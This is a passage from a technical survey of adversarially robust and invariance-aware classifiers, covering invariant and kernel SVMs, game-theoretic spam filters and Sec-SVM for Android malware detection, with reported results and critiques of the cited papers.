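For handwritten digits, Teo and colleagues used 20 transformations: twelve shifts of one or two pixels, rotations by 10 degrees either way, two changes of scale and four shears. They trained SVMs with a Gaussian kernel on only 10 to 50 images per digit, where knowing the invariances should help most, and tested on the standard MNIST test set. The worst-case loss and training on all the virtual copies improved accuracy significantly over an ordinary SVM. The benefit of the worst-case loss over the virtual copies was a smaller classifier, with about half as many support vectors.

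Training on copies also scaled further than the early work suggested. In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007) trained an SVM on about 8.1 million deformed digits, or 135 for each original image. They generated the images as needed and used one processor with about 8 GB of memory, most of it for stored kernel values. Their algorithm selects which examples to process, so it too doesn't treat all the copies equally.

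For spam, Teo and colleagues used the ECML 2006 data and chose each method's settings on a separate tuning set. They averaged the results over the three test inboxes.

| Loss | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | $K$, $l$, $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 74.75% | 83.63% | none |
| FDROP | 81.73% | 87.79% | 14, 0, 1 |
| FSCALE | 83.71% | 89.14% | 10, 0.5, 8 |

Both robust losses beat the hinge loss by far more than chance would explain. FSCALE made about 150 fewer mistakes than FDROP on the 7,500 emails, but it had two more settings to tune, and the significance tests compared the two losses only with the hinge loss.

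The later chapter on feature deletion in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues reports higher scores for both the SVM and FDROP on the same emails, and attributes the difference to preprocessing. Each feature recorded only whether a word occurred, and every message vector was scaled to length 1. This preprocessing alone raised FDROP's accuracy by almost 5 points, more than twice the gain from replacing FDROP with FSCALE. The chapter did not test FSCALE with these features, so it remains open whether inflation still helps without word counts.

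### Later convex work

Much of the later convex work changes the representation of the inputs instead of the loss. With a linear classifier, the penalty on rates of change, $\|w\|_2^2+\sum_i(w\cdot t_i)^2$, is equivalent to an ordinary Euclidean penalty after rescaling the inputs. If the only transformation direction is $t=(0,2)$, the penalty is $w_1^2+5w_2^2$, and dividing the second feature by $\sqrt5$ before training has the same effect. The rescaling shrinks the inputs in the directions in which the transformation moves them, which makes the classifier less sensitive to it. A 2019 method called kernel warping does this for any kernel with a closed formula.

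The formula works only for penalties that are sums of squares. In *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020) argue that when there are many or infinitely many invariances, the largest violation is a more sensible measure than the sum. Penalizing the largest violation makes the usual training problem for a kernel classifier non-convex. They instead solve a small convex problem for each example to produce a new feature vector that reflects the invariances, then train a linear classifier on these vectors.

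The gains on image transformations were modest. With 1,000 training images of 4s and 9s, accuracy was 97.1 per cent for the SVM, 98.0 per cent for kernel warping and 97.8 per cent for the new features. Ma and colleagues present this as a check that the method works, since a sum of squares suits these transformations well.

The new features did better where squares don't fit, such as when one label implies another. With 100 training emails from the Enron collection, they reached 96.2 per cent, compared with 93.1 for an SVM that also used the relationships between labels. The experiments did not include the worst-case loss of Teo and colleagues, so they don't show which approach is better. Ma and colleagues list that loss among regularization methods, which they say lead to nonconvex problems for most structures. But with a fixed kernel, the loss is convex for any set of transformations, so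 the objection applies only when the model also learns its features.

*Proximal Mapping for Deep Regularization* (2020) extends kernel warping to deep networks. It reformulates warping as a step that replaces a representation with a nearby one that violates the invariances less, and a network can apply this step at every layer.

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) studies how many training examples are enough to learn invariance when an adversary picks one transformation for all inputs, such as deleting the same features from each. That number grows with the VC dimension, a measure of richness, of the set of rules that first transform an input and then classify it. For linear classifiers and linear transformations, it is no larger than in ordinary training. Since $w\cdot(Tx)=(T^\top w)\cdot x$, transforming an input and then classifying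 it is the same as applying another linear classifier to the original input.

All these methods encourage invariance on the training examples or near them. Another line of work requires the output to stay the same under every transformation in a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all reorderings of a list. Averaging over the group would achieve this but is impractical for large groups, since a list of just 20 items has about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orderings. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for exactly invariant kernel regression with the same error guarantee as ordinary kernel regression. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) extends such algorithms from finite to infinite groups, and to cases where the learner must discover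 which symmetries within a finite group hold.

Exact invariance suits scientific problems with true symmetries, but a handwritten-digit classifier that is invariant to every rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9.

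## Can the same be done with kernels?

The exact methods above rely on a score that is linear in the raw input. A kernel classifier's score is instead a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x).$$

A common choice for the kernel $k$ is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. Every kernel equals an inner product $\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, where $\phi$ maps inputs to a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The classifier is linear in that space, and its score is $\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$, where $f$ also stands for the weight vector and $\|f\|$ is its length. An SVM can train in this space without computing $\phi$, because training uses only inner products between examples.

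### Why the worst input has no formula

When an input changes, its image in feature space moves along a curved surface. Suppose the score on a single feature is $f(x)=e^{-x^2}-e^{-(x-2)^2}$, which is positive near 0, negative near 2 and zero at 1. An input at 0 with label $+1$ has a score of 0.98. The slope there is −0.07, so a linear formula predicts that moving the input to 1 lowers the score by 0.07, but the move actually lowers it by 0.98, to the decision boundary.

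An adversary could try every position if there were only one feature, but with hundreds the score can have many local minima, and computing the worst change is generally intractable, as Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*.

FDROP runs into a related problem. The dual of an ordinary SVM contains the examples only as inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$, and replacing each with $k(x_i,x_j)$ gives a kernel SVM. FDROP's weights are a sum of partly deleted examples, so its dual contains

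$$\sum_m (1-\lambda_{im})(1-\lambda_{jm})\,x_{im}x_{jm},$$

where $m$ runs over the features. The inner product of the original inputs does not determine this sum. For example, $(1,2)$ has an inner product of 4 with both $(2,1)$ and $(4,0)$, but after deleting the first feature the inner products are 2 and 0.

One could apply the kernel to the damaged inputs instead. The unknown deletions would then be inside an exponential, so the problem would no longer be a quadratic program. Fractional deletions would also no longer be justified. Suppose an input has a single feature with value 2, and a training example has the value 1. With $\gamma=1$, half-deleting the feature makes the two identical, so their similarity is 1, but the similarities after deleting the feature and after keeping it average 0.37. Only whole deletions remain valid, and sorting contributions no longer finds the $K$ most damaging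 ones. The algorithms of Teo and colleagues can still train a kernel classifier on a short list of altered inputs, but for deletions the list is far too long.

### Moving the image instead of the input

The usual way round these problems is to let the adversary move the image $\phi(x_i)$ by any vector $d_i$ in the feature space. The score is linear there, so the linear results carry over. Xu and colleagues prove a kernel version of their theorem on shared budgets. If no linear classifier in the feature space gets every training example right, then

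$$\max_{\sum_i\|d_i\|\le T}\ \sum_i\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i\langle f,\phi(x_i)+d_i\rangle\bigr)=\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_if(x_i)\bigr)+T\|f\| .$$

An ordinary kernel SVM is therefore already a minimax classifier against an adversary who can move the images by a total distance of $T$. However, the condition fails for the most popular kernel, the Gaussian, because it can separate any set of distinct training inputs. The right side is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

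Giving every image its own ball of the same radius does not produce new classifiers either, at least with the hinge loss. The rescaling argument for linear classifiers uses only the norm of the weights, so it also applies here. The result has the same boundary as an ordinary kernel SVM with a smaller $C$.

### A closed form for regression

With squared loss, a ball around each image does change the solution. Ribeiro and colleagues study regression, where $y$ is a number, and let the adversary move each image by at most $\delta$. The worst-case loss is that of adversarially trained linear regression, with the feature-space norm in place of the dual norm:

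$$\bigl(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\bigr)^2 .$$

The formula also gives an upper bound on the loss from changes to the raw input. If changing $x$ to $x+\Delta$ moves $\phi(x)$ by at most $\delta$, then $\phi(x+\Delta)-\phi(x)$ is one of the vectors the feature-space adversary could choose, so the adversary's worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss at $x+\Delta$.

The solver works as in the linear case, except that each round solves a weighted kernel ridge regression with the penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$. With $n$ examples, a round takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, and a few rounds are usually enough.

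As in the linear case, the penalty adapts to the noise. If $r_i$ is the current error on example $i$, the next round gives that example the weight $1+\delta\|f\|/|r_i|$ and sets the penalty to

$$\lambda=\delta^2+\frac{\delta}{\|f\|}\cdot\text{average of }|r_i| .$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and $\|f\|=2$, an average error of 0.5 gives $\lambda=0.035$, and an average error of 2 gives $\lambda=0.11$.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that training with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ gives an error of order $\sigma R/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $R$ is the norm of the true function. Kernel ridge regression achieves the same rate only if the designer sets $\lambda$ using the ratio $\sigma/R$. If that ratio is unknown, its bound is of order $(\sigma^2+R^2)/\sqrt n$, which is about ten times larger when $\sigma$ is ten times $R$ or a tenth of it. The theorem covers the error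 at the training inputs, and they expect but have not proved the same rate for new inputs. A radius that shrinks as $n$ grows suits only clean data, because a defender who expects attacks of a fixed size needs a fixed radius.

On clean benchmark data, the method with its default radius matched or outperformed kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked the test inputs of Abalone, a standard regression data set. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse.

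| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack of 0.1 | Each feature shifted by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space adversary, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space adversary, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space adversary, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space adversary, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
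| Input-space adversary, each feature | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius added robustness without reducing clean accuracy. The comparison with input-space training is less informative. The input-space models did hardly better than ridge regression, even against the type of attack they had trained on, which suggests that their training went badly. The paper also gives their training radius as 0.05 in the text but 0.1 in the table. These results fit the paper's suggestion that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize.

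### How far does a feature-space ball reach?

To know what protection a radius $\delta$ buys, a designer has to translate it into changes of the raw input. For the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)=1$, so

$$\|\phi(x+\Delta)-\phi(x)\|^2=2-2e^{-\gamma\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

This is at most $\delta^2$ exactly when

$$\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{2}{2-\delta^2}} .$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the ball covers input changes of up to 0.37.

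The table in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper uses $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$ in this formula, which gives 0.54. A change of that size moves the image by 0.71, well outside the ball. The mistake comes from the appendix, which sets the distance, rather than its square, equal to $2-2k(x,x')$. The table's entries for the exponential and Laplacian kernels have the same error. The error matters most for small radii. With $\delta=0.01$, the table's formula gives protection up to 0.071, ten times the correct 0.0071. The error doesn't affect the proof of the upper bound or the experiments, which attacked the inputs directly.

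Even with the correct radius, the ball gives a conservative guarantee because it contains many points that are not the image of any input. In the one-feature example, the input at 0 must move by 1 to reach the boundary. Its score is 0.98 and $\|f\|$ is 1.40, so a change of size 0.70 in feature space is enough to bring the score to zero. A ball of that radius covers input changes of up to 0.53, so the guarantee is about half the true distance. If the negative center were at 10 instead of 2, the true distance would be 5, but the guarantee would barely change.

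A Gaussian kernel also limits robustness, however much data is available. It maps every input to a vector of length 1, so an adversary with radius 1 in feature space can move any of these vectors to the origin, where a classifier without a bias always scores 0. With $\gamma=1$, this radius covers input changes of only up to 0.83. A smaller $\gamma$ covers larger changes but makes the classifier smoother, so it may no longer fit the data.

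### Classification with a different radius for each input

Maggioni and Spinelli translate in the other direction. They start from a limit $\eta$ on the change to the raw input and derive the radius of a feature-space ball that contains all its effects. Their formula for the Gaussian kernel agrees with the one above. For the kernel $(x\cdot x')^2$ the radius is $2\|x\|\eta+\eta^2$, so larger inputs need larger balls. If the limit applies to each feature separately, they first enclose the resulting box in a Euclidean ball of radius $\sqrt d\,\eta$, where $d$ is the number of features.

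Their classifier requires each example's margin to exceed its usual target by

$$\delta_i\sum_j\sqrt{k(x_j,x_j)}\;|u_j| ,$$

where $u_j$ is the coefficient of training example $j$. They prove that this protects against every permitted input change, and call the result equivalent to the original robust problem. However, the proof bounds the adversary's effect on each kernel value separately, as if one movement could do the most damage to all of them at once. The sum is therefore at least $\|f\|$ and usually larger. In the one-feature example it is 2 instead of 1.40, which reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.53 to 0.36. In return, training becomes a linear program when the penalty is the sum of the $|u_j|$.

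Maggioni and Spinelli tested the method on 12 public data sets with 68 to 1,055 examples, averaging over 96 random splits. On every data set, at least one of three types of uncertainty set gave a lower error than the version without an adversary. On a breast cancer data set, the error fell from 3.02 to 2.39 per cent. Most gains were proportionally smaller, and some may come from selection, because Maggioni and Spinelli chose the kernel by its test error and tried seven sizes of uncertainty set. The largest relative gain was on a dermatology data set, where the error fell from 1.64 to 0.55 per cent, but the SVM in the software library scikit-learn had an error of 0.11 per cent. The method beat that SVM on eight of ten two-class data sets.

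All these tests used clean data, so they measure regularization more than resistance to attack. They also show that an oversized uncertainty set can do harm. On the same breast cancer data, the classifier labeled every malignant tumor benign once the set exceeded a fairly small size.

### Are kernel classifiers robust without an adversary?

A classifier trained only on clean data may still withstand attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared kernel classifiers with neural networks on five image datasets (clothing, handwritten Japanese characters, digits, house numbers and everyday objects) and three tabular datasets. The kernel classifiers used squared, hinge or logistic loss with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel. The neural networks were a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a much larger one (WideResNet).

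On the images, the attacker could change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ or change the image as a whole by a limited Euclidean distance. Yadav and colleagues ran two attacks that follow the gradient of the loss for many small steps, and counted whichever did more damage. They also ran an attack that uses only the model's outputs, to check that misleading gradients had not blocked the first two. For the tables, they used an attack that keeps the altered rows valid.

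Kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the attacks got stronger. The difference reached 40 percentage points with ten classes. The largest reported difference was with two clothing classes at $\varepsilon=20/255$, where a Gaussian kernel classifier with logistic loss was 70.3 points more accurate than the fully connected network.

Some kernel classifiers also beat networks trained against an adversary. These are the accuracies on the Japanese characters at $\varepsilon=40/255$, where guessing would score about 10 per cent.

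| Classifier | Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | ordinary | 73.4% |
| LeNet | adversarial | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | adversarial | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss (SVM) | ordinary | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | ordinary | 12.5% |

The networks had trained against shifts of only 16/255, so this test was much harder than their training. Kernel classifiers with the same type of kernel reached 73 per cent accuracy with one loss and below 17 per cent with the other two, so a Gaussian kernel does not guarantee robustness. In exchange for its robustness, the logistic classifier had lower clean accuracy than almost every other model on the ten-class tasks.

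The advantage shrinks on harder images. On house numbers, a Gaussian kernel classifier got only 62.6 per cent of unaltered images right, and 34.4 per cent under an attack with $\varepsilon=8/255$. A version that also learns which directions in the input matter got 82.5 per cent of unaltered images right, but only 21.3 per cent under the same attack. On two-class tasks with everyday objects, kernels beat the fully connected network by at most 4 points, and LeNet did as well as the kernels or better.

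Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for networks may overstate the robustness of kernels, but think this unlikely because the loss of a kernel classifier should be smooth. They also note that they used only norm-bounded attacks on images, chose data sets on which kernels are competitive, and offer no theoretical guarantee. Their check with an output-only attack found misleading slopes in one family of models, which approximates the Laplacian kernel with random features. The check is useful but limited, because this attack also estimates slopes, from small differences in the output. The measured accuracies are therefore upper bounds on the true ones. For a two-class Gaussian classifier, the feature-space ball would give a loose lower bound.

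### Penalizing the slope at each example

Yadav and colleagues also train kernel classifiers against changes to the raw input. They approximate the adversary's effect by the slope of the score at each training input. With logistic loss and two classes, an adversary who can shift each feature by $\varepsilon$ then raises the loss by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$, so training minimizes

$$\sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\bigr)+\varepsilon\sum_i\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1+\frac\lambda2\|f\|^2 .$$

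The gradient at a fixed input is linear in $f$, so the problem is convex. For a linear score, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the new term is an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty.

The objective bounds the worst-case loss only when the score is nearly linear within the adversary's reach. In the one-feature example with $\varepsilon=1$, the penalty is 0.07, but the attack raises the logistic loss by 0.37. The method can therefore underestimate the adversary, whereas the feature-space ball overestimates it.

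The solution is a sum of kernel values and their derivatives at the training inputs, with one coefficient for each example and one for each feature of each example. Ten classes would need ten times as many coefficients, or 471 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Yadav and colleagues show that the slope-based problem has a solution with a simpler structure that needs only about 48 million. However, the set of functions with that structure is not convex, so their ten-class algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find a global optimum.

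Adversarial training made the kernel classifiers more robust than ordinary training did, but took much longer. With ten classes, training time rose from about 30 seconds to 24 hours, while adversarially training LeNet took 12 minutes. On the clothing images, the adversarially trained kernel classifier had the lowest clean accuracy of all the models.

### Why did earlier studies find kernel SVMs fragile?

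In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), attacks succeeded against SVMs with linear and nonlinear kernels, on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 master's thesis by Wang that found SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels not robust. They also cite a 2017 study by Han and Rubinstein, which found that carefully making a Gaussian kernel less smooth greatly increased an SVM's resistance to gradient-based attacks.

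These results conflict less than they seem to. Yadav and colleagues mainly compare kernels with networks, and a kernel classifier can be fragile under attack but still more robust than a network. Their own Gaussian SVM kept only 16 per cent accuracy in the test above. The settings also matter. Yadav and colleagues attribute their better results to the Laplacian kernel and to proper tuning of the Gaussian one. Like Han and Rubinstein, they found less smooth kernels more robust, and they found the same for narrower kernels, whose similarity fades over a shorter distance. Slope-following attacks are least reliable as tests of narrow kernels, because the score can be almost flat around an input and still change sign a short distance away.

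Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) also rely on the choice of kernel in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*. They wanted secure classifiers that take no more computation to train than ordinary ones, because the complexity and training time of adversary-aware methods hinder their use. They choose a suitable kernel, adjust its parameters and penalize errors on one class more than errors on the other, without simulating an adversary. Their tests on spam and PDF malware supported this approach.

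The aim is a boundary that encloses the legitimate data more tightly. At points far from every training example, a Gaussian kernel's values approach zero, so the bias alone determines the class. If the bias favors "malicious", an attacker has to make a file resemble a legitimate one to evade the classifier, not just make it unusual.

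## Do robust classifiers hold up against attackers who do not follow the model?

The adversary in minimax training aims only to raise the classifier's loss and can make any change its budget allows. Real attackers have other aims and different limits. A spammer wants people to read the message and respond, so a disguise that removes the sales pitch is worthless. Someone with a stolen credit card can avoid suspicion by making modest purchases, but each one brings in less money. Attackers can also make changes that the designer left out of the uncertainty set, such as replacing a word with a synonym. A robust classifier may therefore be too cautious about some changes and unprepared for others.

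### Two limits on how far spam can move

In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) let the adversary alter only the malicious examples, labeled $+1$, because a spammer can't rewrite other people's mail. They compare two uncertainty sets.

In the free-range model, each feature may move a fraction $C_f$ of the way to the lowest or highest value it can take. The attacker only has to know these ranges. The worst attack pushes every feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin of a malicious example by

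$$C_f\sum_j\max\bigl(w_j(x_j-x_j^{\min}),\ w_j(x_j-x_j^{\max})\bigr).$$

In the earlier example, with $w=(3,-4)$, $x=(2,1)$ and a margin of 2, suppose both features range from 0 to 4. With $C_f=0.2$, the attack lowers the margin by $0.2\times(3\times2+4\times3)=3.6$, which is enough to cause an error.

The restrained model assumes that the attacker moves each malicious example towards a target $x^t$ that resembles legitimate data, such as the average legitimate message, and can't go all the way without losing what made the message worth sending. Feature $j$ may cover at most this share of the distance to the target:

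$$s_j=C_\xi\left(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|x_j^t-x_j|}{|x_j|+|x_j^t|}\right).$$

Both constants lie between 0 and 1, and a larger $C_\delta$ or a smaller $C_\xi$ means a weaker attacker. Suppose a word occurs 4 times in a spam message and once in the average legitimate one, with $C_\xi=1$ and $C_\delta=0.5$. The fraction is 3/5, so the share is 0.7 and the spammer can remove 2.1 of the 3 surplus occurrences. For a word missing from the message, the fraction is always 1, so the share is zero when $C_\delta=1$. The attacker then cannot add missing words, which is one of the oldest tricks against spam filters.

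The attacker moves only the features that lower the score when moved, so the margin drops by $\sum_j s_j\max(0,\,w_j(x_j-x_j^t))$. Both damage terms are convex in the weights. Linear programming duality turns each training problem into a quadratic program with two extra variables per feature per example.

### Guessing the attacker's strength

Zhou and colleagues tested the classifiers on SpamBase, with about 230 training emails, and on a collection of 350,000 web pages, each described by 254 byte counts, with 3,500 training pages. The simulated attacker moved each spam example a fraction $f$ of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. At $f=1$ every spam example becomes a copy of a legitimate one, so no classifier can tell them apart. The table gives the accuracy for smaller values of $f$.

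| Data | Classifier | No attack | $f=0.3$ | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBase | SVM | 88.1% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| SpamBase | Free-range, $C_f=0.5$ | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| SpamBase | Restrained, $C_\delta=0.5$ | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Web pages | SVM | 87.4% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| Web pages | Free-range, $C_f=0.3$ | 76.0% | 74.6% | 73.2% | 64.3% |
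| Web pages | Free-range, $C_f=0.7$ | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Web pages | Restrained, $C_\xi=0.5$ | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |

On SpamBase, overestimating the attacker did less harm than underestimating it. On unaltered mail, the most pessimistic restrained classifier ($C_\delta=0.1$) was about 5 points less accurate than the SVM. At $f=0.7$, the most optimistic one ($C_\delta=0.9$) was about 9 points less accurate than the better settings.

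On the web pages, where the two classes lie closer together, pessimism did much more harm. With $C_f=0.7$ or more, the free-range classifier gave every page the same label, so its accuracy didn't depend on the attack. The restrained classifier avoided this. Zhou and colleagues write that it loses no accuracy when there is no attack, but in their results its accuracy on unaltered pages falls from 87.3 to 82.2 per cent as $C_\xi$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

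The test attacks were designed to match neither training model, to avoid biasing the results. But they still move spam towards legitimate data, which is the direction the restrained model assumes. The comparison therefore favors the restrained model over the free-range one, and neither was tested against an attacker who targeted the classifier's weights.

Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the constants by starting from attacks that experts consider plausible and raising the assumed strength until accuracy begins to drop. They also note that each feature can have its own constant when some features are known to be fixed.

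### A game between senders and filters

A different approach gives the attacker costs of its own instead of a limit. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, treat everyone who sends email, honest or not, as one player whose aim is to get messages delivered. If $\dot x_i$ is the altered version of message $x_i$, spam has the label $+1$ and all messages count equally, the filter and the senders minimize

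$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot\dot x_i}\bigr)+\frac{\rho_f}{2}\|w\|_2^2
\quad\text{and}\quad
\frac1n\sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{\,w\cdot\dot x_i}\bigr)+\frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_i\|\dot x_i-x_i\|_2^2 .$$

The senders want low scores for all their messages but incur a penalty for every alteration, and $\rho_s$ sets the size of that penalty. The two players have opposing interests on spam, but both want legitimate mail to score low. The minimax adversary, in contrast, would also try to get legitimate mail misclassified if the uncertainty set allowed it.

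Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. A filter designer can rely on the equilibrium only if it is unique. If there are two, the filter might follow one and the senders the other, and that combination can be arbitrarily bad for both.

An equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex and the players choose from bounded convex sets. For it to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature at every score, as the two logistic losses above do, and the penalties must be strong enough. With equal weights on all messages, the condition is

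$$\rho_f\,\rho_s\ge1 .$$

If the penalty for altering a message is small, say $\rho_s=0.25$, the filter needs a penalty of at least $\rho_f=4$. The hinge loss has a kink, so Brückner and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation for their Nash version of the SVM.

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had published an earlier uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. It split a matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the sum had the same property. That can fail when the matrices aren't symmetric. For example, both eigenvalues of

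$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and of}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

are 1, but the sum of the two matrices has the eigenvalues 6 and −2. The corrected conditions seem to be somewhat stricter than necessary. In experiments on email, two different algorithms still reached the same solution from every starting point when $\rho_f\rho_s$ was a quarter of the required value. With much smaller values, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

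### Letting the filter move first

The assumption that spammers don't know the filter is doubtful, because they can test it by sending messages through it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models a game in which the learner chooses a filter first and the senders respond to it, as in minimax training, but the senders minimize their own costs instead of maximizing the filter's loss.

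This makes training harder. The filter's problem contains the senders' problem as a constraint, and such two-level problems are NP-hard even when everything is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify the problem by allowing features to take any real value. The best response for each message is then to move it directly opposite to the weight vector, and a single equation determines how far. This leaves an ordinary optimization problem with one extra variable per message. It isn't convex, so a standard solver finds only a local optimum, and a designer who models this more realistic attacker loses minimax training's guarantee of a global optimum.

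If the senders' loss is proportional to the score, every message moves by $-w/\rho_s$ and its score falls by $\|w\|_2^2/\rho_s$. With $w=(3,-4)$ and $\rho_s=50$, the drop is 0.5. To incur no hinge loss, spam then needs a margin of 1.5 before the attack, while legitimate mail needs only 0.5. If the classifier has a bias that it can choose freely, training produces an ordinary SVM whose threshold for calling a message spam is lowered by exactly the expected drop. Part of this filter's success in the tests below may therefore come from the lower threshold.

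If the senders' loss is instead the negative of the filter's loss, the game becomes minimax training. With the hinge loss, it reduces to the SVM for invariances of Teo and colleagues.

### Tests on later email

These studies tested their filters on real mail that arrived after the training data. They used four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages each, sorted by date. The mail came from an email provider (2007 to 2010), public mailing lists (1999 to 2006), the authors' own mailboxes (2005 to 2010) and a public competition (about three months of 2007). The training sets held 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail. The authors split the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive blocks and compared the filters on each block by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam.

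The table shows the number of blocks, out of 80, on which each method was significantly better or worse than an SVM. In 2011 the SVM for invariances guarded against rescaled features, as FSCALE does. In 2012 it guarded against the deletion of up to 25 words, as FDROP does.

| Study | Method | Better : worse than ordinary SVM | Better : worse than SVM for invariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | SVM for invariances (rescaling) | 64 : 2 | |
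| 2011 | Filter first, worst-case senders | 50 : 8 | 10 : 39 |
| 2011 | Filter first, linear cost | 54 : 6 | 23 : 20 |
| 2011 | Filter first, logistic cost | 69 : 6 | 30 : 18 |
| 2011 | Nash, logistic loss | 72 : 0 | 40 : 6 |
| 2012 | SVM for invariances (deletion) | 20 : 30 | |
| 2012 | Nash, logistic loss | 57 : 8 | 57 : 5 |
| 2012 | Nash SVM | 65 : 2 | 57 : 3 |

Here, the filter trained to withstand deletion did worse than an ordinary SVM more often than it did better. That contrasts with FDROP's large gain on the ECML data, where the test mail came from other people's inboxes. Training for rescaling helped a great deal. The two studies tuned their methods differently, so the type of attack may not explain the whole difference, but the equilibrium suggests that deletion is too narrow a model because senders also add words. For the provider's mail, the Nash logistic filter's simulated senders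 added about 22 words to each spam message and deleted about 31. They altered legitimate messages by fewer than two words on average.

Moving first made little difference. The filter-first version with logistic cost was better than the Nash version on 16 blocks and worse on 14.

The counts show how often a method was ahead but not by how much. On the competition data, all the filters performed similarly, probably because three months is too short for the mail to change much. The game models' advantage also shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages, and the Nash filters took up to 150 times as long to train as their ordinary counterparts. Four hundred messages is very little for a spam filter, so these results apply more to new filters than to established ones.

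The Nash filters also scored lower on mail that didn't change. In a separate test, Brückner and colleagues simulated senders who followed the equilibrium. On the provider's mail, the F-measure of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.957 without this attack to 0.912 under it, while the Nash version scored 0.924 without it and 0.925 under it.

Designers who use these models still have to guess the attacker's strength, now expressed as $\rho_s$. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_s$ from the most recent training mail, but the F-measure on that mail hardly changed with its value. They concluded that $\rho_s$ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future, and used fixed values that had generally worked well.

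### Capping the weights in a malware detector

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) again limit the number of changes an attacker can make, and they don't simulate an adversary in the training loss. They study Drebin, a malware detector that describes each Android app by the text strings it contains, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Each string is a feature with the value 0 or 1, and a linear SVM separates malware from harmless apps.

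Flipping a binary feature changes the score by the size of its weight, so $K$ changes can lower the score by at most $K$ times the largest weight. Their method, Sec-SVM, limits this drop by adding the upper and lower bounds on each weight to the usual SVM objective. Training remains convex, and the only change to stochastic gradient descent is clipping the weights after each step. On average, the largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. To lower the score by 5, an attacker would therefore need at least two changes against the ordinary SVM and ten against Sec-SVM.

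This fits the theory of Xu and colleagues, in which a limit on total movement corresponds to a penalty on the largest weight. Sec-SVM also keeps the Euclidean penalty.

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, which at least five antivirus scanners had flagged. They trained on 30,000 apps, kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, and repeated the experiment ten times. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless apps. Without an attack, the best method, which averaged many SVMs, detected over 96 per cent of the malware, and Sec-SVM detected only slightly less.

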